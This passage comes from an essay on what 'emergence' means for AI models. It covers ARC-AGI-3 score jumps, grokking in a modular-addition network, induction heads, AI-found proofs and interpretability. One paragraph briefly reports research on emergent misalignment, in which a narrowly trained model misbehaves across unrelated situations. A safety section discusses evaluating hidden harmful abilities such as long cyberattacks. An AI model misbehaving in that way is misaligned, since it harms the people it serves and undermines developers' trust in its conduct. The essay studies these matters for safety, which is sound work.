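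By the 2022 definition, the same models' mathematical ability was emergent relative to the ordinary extrapolation but arguably not relative to the one that used hints. Hempel and Oppenheim had likewise argued that emergence in general is relative to the available theory. Extrapolating from hints requires problems with worked solutions, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

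### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a recent case of a very steep rise. In this set of turn-based games, players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, though only with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

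The setups differ in what the model can keep from one request to the next. The standard one lets it carry forward notes it writes, while the other preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Scores also depend on the amount of reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The result depends on both the model and the setup. The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the setup alone, since a setup can't play the games by itself.

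This rise doesn't show that the ability is emergent in any non-epistemic sense, because it was measured over time rather than across otherwise similar models of different sizes. The March and November systems could differ in data, training after pretraining and setup, as well as size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can shift performance substantially even when the computation used for pretraining stays the same.

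The scores could also hide steady progress. Suppose a system must get all ten steps right to finish a game. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, it finishes 0.6% of its games. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Nobody has shown that this explains the rise on ARC-AGI-3, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

An unlimited observer would agree that GPT-6.2 Astra can win games that the models of March couldn't. That satisfies only the first half of the 2022 definition, and the longer ladder satisfies that half too. Showing more would require finding out what changed inside the systems, and Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that little is known about how Astra works.

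### Other things people call emergent

AI researchers also use "emergent" in ways that have nothing to do with jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a list by Rogers and Luccioni that includes any property a model has "despite not being explicitly trained for it". Dong and colleagues found an example when they partly predicted the length of a model's answer from its internal state, before the model had produced a word of it. Models develop this internal signal while learning to predict text. The signal is already detectable in models with 1.5 billion parameters and improves only weakly with size, so it is emergent in this sense but not in Wei and colleagues' sense.

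Other researchers call a behavior emergent when the developers didn't intend it. Berti and colleagues describe work showing that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This use of the word depends on what the developers intended. If somebody had deliberately trained a model to misbehave in the same way, its behavior wouldn't be called emergent, though it could be just as harmful.

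A third use of "emergence" applies to groups. Berti and colleagues also report that when many AI agents interact, they can settle on shared conventions that nobody gave them, and that a minority of agents can sometimes change the convention for everyone. This use is closer to what philosophers and physicists mean by the word, because a convention is a feature of the group. It lasts because the agents reinforce it in one another, much as the atoms in a magnet keep one another aligned.

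These uses are independent, since an ability can be untrained but predictable, or intended but sudden. A safety team therefore learns very little from a report that a model has "emergent" behavior until it knows which use applies.

### Why unpredictability matters for safety

Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that large models might have harmful abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that developers might find these abilities hard to anticipate. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most jumps, this problem is easier to solve, but it remains. Safeguards take time to build, so developers can still be unprepared for a jump that was predictable if nobody predicted it.

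The arithmetic of the ten-step game applies to harmful tasks too. A model that fails almost every attempt at a long cyberattack may already get most steps right, so a score near zero is poor evidence that the next model will also fail. Evaluators can get earlier warning by scoring the steps separately, running many attempts, or giving the model part of the solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the last method and recommend it partly for this purpose.

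Results also vary between training runs. A smaller model may lack a dangerous skill because of bad luck in training, and a developer that trained only one model of that size can't tell whether that happened. Better forecasting doesn't help with abilities that nobody tests for. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model accepts almost any input, so its developers may not learn of an ability until a user happens to ask for it.

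## Evidence from inside AI models

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that emergence is a matter of how a model is organized inside, which a test score can't show. They note that most of the roughly 100 papers in Berti and colleagues' survey equate emergence with the sudden appearance of an ability. They think a claim of emergence needs evidence of new coarse-grained variables inside the network. Someone who knew those variables could predict the model's behavior while ignoring most of its weights (the values learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes from a particular input).

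Suppose one program stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and another adds digit by digit and carries. Both get all these sums right, but only the second has an internal variable, the carry, that does the same job in thousands of sums. A tester could tell the programs apart by asking them to add three-digit numbers, so behavior provides some evidence about what is inside. But that evidence is indirect, and nobody knows exactly which problems a large model has seen in training.

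Sudden improvement is no better as evidence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last control loop, and then work perfectly. Its performance jumps, but nobody would call that emergence.

They list five conditions and say that the term usually applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organization with a simpler description.
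2. Criticality: the system changes abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new organization has a new description.
3. Compression: the system itself uses compressed representations, which make it more accurate or efficient.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a small set of elements, like an alphabet, in which to encode regularities.
5. Generalization: abilities that come from one task help with different ones.

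The phrase "at least some" is vague, and a researcher can test the fifth condition without looking inside the model. But according to the paper, every emergence claim also requires a coarse-graining that compresses the description and still predicts what happens. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to evidence than as a definition.

### Structure from simple parts or from the world

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergent structure. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce something complex. For example, squeezing a quartz crystal makes its silicon and oxygen atoms together produce a voltage. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs structure from a complex environment.

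Language models are of the second kind, since training adjusts every parameter individually to fit an enormous amount of text. A structure that looks new might therefore be copied from the text. In the extreme case, a model would match every detail of its environment separately and form no coarse-grained variables.

This is a good reason to look inside the models. But Krakauer and colleagues go further and say that we would hardly call a behavior emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. That seems wrong if emergence is a matter of organization, because a system's organization doesn't depend on how it arose. Their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and insects that leave chemical trails, and evolution shaped the rules those animals follow.

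### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer network small enough to analyze part by part. It learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is once around the clock plus 37, so the answer is 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorized the training pairs, getting all of them right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalization grokking.

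The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is called a frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is right.

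One frequency isn't enough to pick out the right answer reliably. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it gave them equal weight, the cosines would add up to 5 for the right answer and only about 1.4 for the answer that is wrong by 8.

Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers could follow its growth. They calculated the network's loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both losses changed steadily before accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases, in which the network first memorizes, then builds the circular mechanism, and finally loses what it memorized. Accuracy jumps in the last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorized solution had been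 interfering with the general one. Weight decay, a pressure during training to keep weights small, gradually removed that noise.

So the new organization was mostly in place before accuracy jumped, and a researcher who used the jump to date the change would date it too late.

These measures don't carry over easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the best indicator of progress depended on the operation. For addition it was how few frequencies dominated, while for multiplication it was whether the weights favored sines or cosines. So someone who doesn't yet know what a network is learning may not know which indicator to watch.

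### Parity and the progress that loss conceals

In an earlier experiment, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parity tasks, in which the networks had to tell whether an odd number of certain bits were on without being told which bits mattered. As with the three lamps, knowing only part of the rule is useless. The networks learned abruptly after a long flat period, but *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that they were already making progress during that period.

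Barak and colleagues show that training strengthens the right solution little by little rather than finding it by blind search, but neither the loss nor the error rate reveals this progress. A blind search would look much the same on those measures, because a network that tried sets of three bits out of 50 at random would fail until it happened to find the right one among 19,600.

A small example shows how training can make progress even when no smaller set of the relevant bits predicts the answer. Suppose there are five bits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. Over all 32 inputs, the first bit alone is unrelated to the answer. But suppose a neuron is active only when most of the bits are +1, which is true of 16 inputs. Over those 16, the answer multiplied by the first bit averages 3/8, and so does the answer multiplied by the second bit. For each of the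 other three bits, the average is −1/8.

In the simplest kind of training, each weight changes in proportion to this average. The weights on the two relevant bits therefore change three times as much as the others, and in the opposite direction, well before the network's answers improve. This difference exists because the neuron's activity depends on all five bits at once.

### Induction heads and other reorganizations

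*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known example in language models. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, a model can predict "Lovelace" even if the name never appeared in its training data. It uses two attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. One head marks each word with the word that came before it. The other, the induction head, finds the earlier position marked "Ada" and copies the word at that position, "Lovelace", as its prediction.

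Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Induction heads require chaining two attention heads across layers. Models with only one layer can't do this, and they showed no such change until the researchers altered their architecture to make one layer enough. Removing the induction heads from small models took away most of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

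Neither head can continue a repeated name alone, but no higher-level cause acts on them. One part passes information to another, as with the logic gate that enforced parity among the lamps.

Krakauer and colleagues describe a more general kind of reorganization that Guth and Ménard found in an image-processing network. As such networks grow, their error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues reject this pattern as evidence of emergence, though some researchers have called it emergent, because ordinary linear regression can show it too. They are more impressed that the statistics of the network's weights change from an exponential pattern to a scale-free one when the error peaks.

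Roughly, in an exponential pattern a few directions account for nearly all the variation in the weights, while in a scale-free pattern many directions contribute. If each direction had half the variation of the one before, the tenth would have 1/512 as much as the first. If the *n*th direction instead had 1/*n* as much variation as the first, the tenth would have 1/10 as much.

Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability. The change seems to be a real reorganization, but its timing alone doesn't show that it causes the improvement. To show that, someone would have to prevent or undo the reorganization and see whether performance suffers.

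### Questions for a claimed capability

Lawhead proposes that an emergent feature is a constraint on how a system can behave. If that is right, anyone who calls a feature of an AI model emergent should be able to say which states or transitions inside the model it rules out, whether the restriction persists across prompts, training runs and small changes to the weights, and whether changing the proposed macroscopic variable changes the model's behavior as predicted.

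In the modular addition network, the proposed variable is the sum on the 113-hour clock. Grouping the 12,769 pairs by this sum gives 113 groups of 113 pairs each. As with parity, knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help you predict the sum if the other is random.

Any network that adds correctly must give the same answer to 100 + 50 and 60 + 90, but so would a complete table of answers. Evidence of the restriction therefore has to come from inside the network. Its middle layer has 512 neurons, but the output weights make the answer depend almost entirely on ten directions in their activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A formula with five adjustable coefficients accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, of which there are about 1.4 million.

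The restriction is also fairly persistent. It holds for pairs the network never saw in training. All five training runs generalized, though each began with different random weights. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same mechanism with other prime numbers and numbers of layers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found it in a different type of network.

But only some networks add with a handful of circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple networks without attention used as many as *n*/2 frequencies to add modulo *n*, which would be 56 for the 113-hour clock, and that changing the training settings produced different circuits. A researcher therefore has to check each kind of network.

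Replacing the network's output scores with the five-coefficient formula reduced the loss on test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula left out was mostly noise. A more direct test of stability under changes to the network would be to randomly change every weight slightly and check whether the ten directions remain.

As predicted, removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. In the study of recurrent networks, interventions on the weights also linked the frequencies to high accuracy.

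Removing the frequencies shows only that the network needs them, not that they determine its answer. A stricter test would rotate the point for each frequency *k* by 2π*k*/113 and check that the answer goes up by exactly one. Rotating only one of the five points would mean that they no longer all represented the same sum, and the right answer should lose some of its lead. Even if both predictions held, that wouldn't make the sum an additional cause, because rotating the points means changing the activity of neurons.

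I think there is a good case for calling this network's feature emergent. The feature formed gradually and can be derived from the weights, both of which are compatible with weak emergence. It clearly meets the conditions of compression and novel bases. It generalizes only modestly, since the unseen pairs belong to the same task.

OthelloGPT is a less certain example of emergence. Its developers trained the network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. The board position is a natural macroscopic variable, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. But Krakauer and colleagues cite a later study that describes the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that the representation causes the network's predictions. Whether OthelloGPT counts as emergent depends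 on how much the representation compresses the move sequences and on what happens when someone changes it.

### Proofs of open problems

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". A calculator is very capable, but it can't draw an analogy between two of its functions or adapt one to a new purpose, whereas a good mathematician uses a few compact ideas to explain many things. In 2025, they thought language models had emergent capabilities at best, and saw little reason to expect them to be intelligent.

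The comparison with calculators now looks much weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers.

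The models can't have memorized these proofs, because no one had found them before. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a single internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics by September. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

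Krakauer and colleagues could reply that these systems solve problems by brute force and don't understand the solutions. They allow that language models might be very useful for problems that require brute force. But pure trial and error is not a plausible explanation. A proof with 100 steps and ten options at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The models must have some way of ignoring nearly all the possibilities.

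They could also point out that people with compact ideas can usually explain them in a few words. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI, and Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. But a badly written paper is weak evidence about how its author found the result. Formal proofs also have to spell out steps that mathematicians skip, so their length doesn't show how many ideas they contain.

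The proofs are therefore strong evidence that these models can solve new problems in many fields, which is well beyond what a calculator does. But Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence by what happens inside a system, and the proofs don't show whether the models rely on a small number of reusable ideas. By that definition, a lack of evidence that they do is no reason to think the models aren't intelligent.

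Comparing people with monkeys suggests a more useful test. Both can learn by trial and error to group arbitrary symbols by context, and their neurons come to represent the groups in a similar arrangement. People can also reach that arrangement within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody had demonstrated this in a language model. Researchers could test for it by giving a model a short explanation in its prompt and checking whether its activations rearrange as they do after long training on examples.

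### Looking inside large models

The questions are much harder to answer for the models that produced these proofs than for a network with 512 neurons. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand its models' mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team has shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have also been hard to produce. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

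Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are tangled. The famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that the two share. He also reports that later architectural improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in such a model's last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in the model's size or training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and others, 2026), by his colleagues at the company Goodfire, similarly describes the neurons of language models as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

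Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and it has critics. One of them, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Even if Cammarata is right, a description of every neuron wouldn't be enough. Someone could describe each of the three lamps perfectly and still miss the parity rule. Researchers would also have to find the variables that many neurons encode together, though good descriptions of the neurons would make the search easier.

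The numerical measures of emergence don't avoid this problem, because someone has to choose a coarse-graining first. Calculating effective information directly is also impossible at this scale, because an experimenter would have to put the layer into every possible state. If each of its 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ states.

Some tools can at least help researchers find candidate variables. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Researchers could then change one of those variables and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

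Another approach starts from behavior. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) argues that researchers should first sort what models do into categories that explain performance across many tasks, and then use those categories to guide the search for mechanisms. If a model's scores on several apparently unrelated tasks rise and fall together across training runs, the tasks may depend on a shared variable. If so, intervening on that variable should change the model's performance on all of them.
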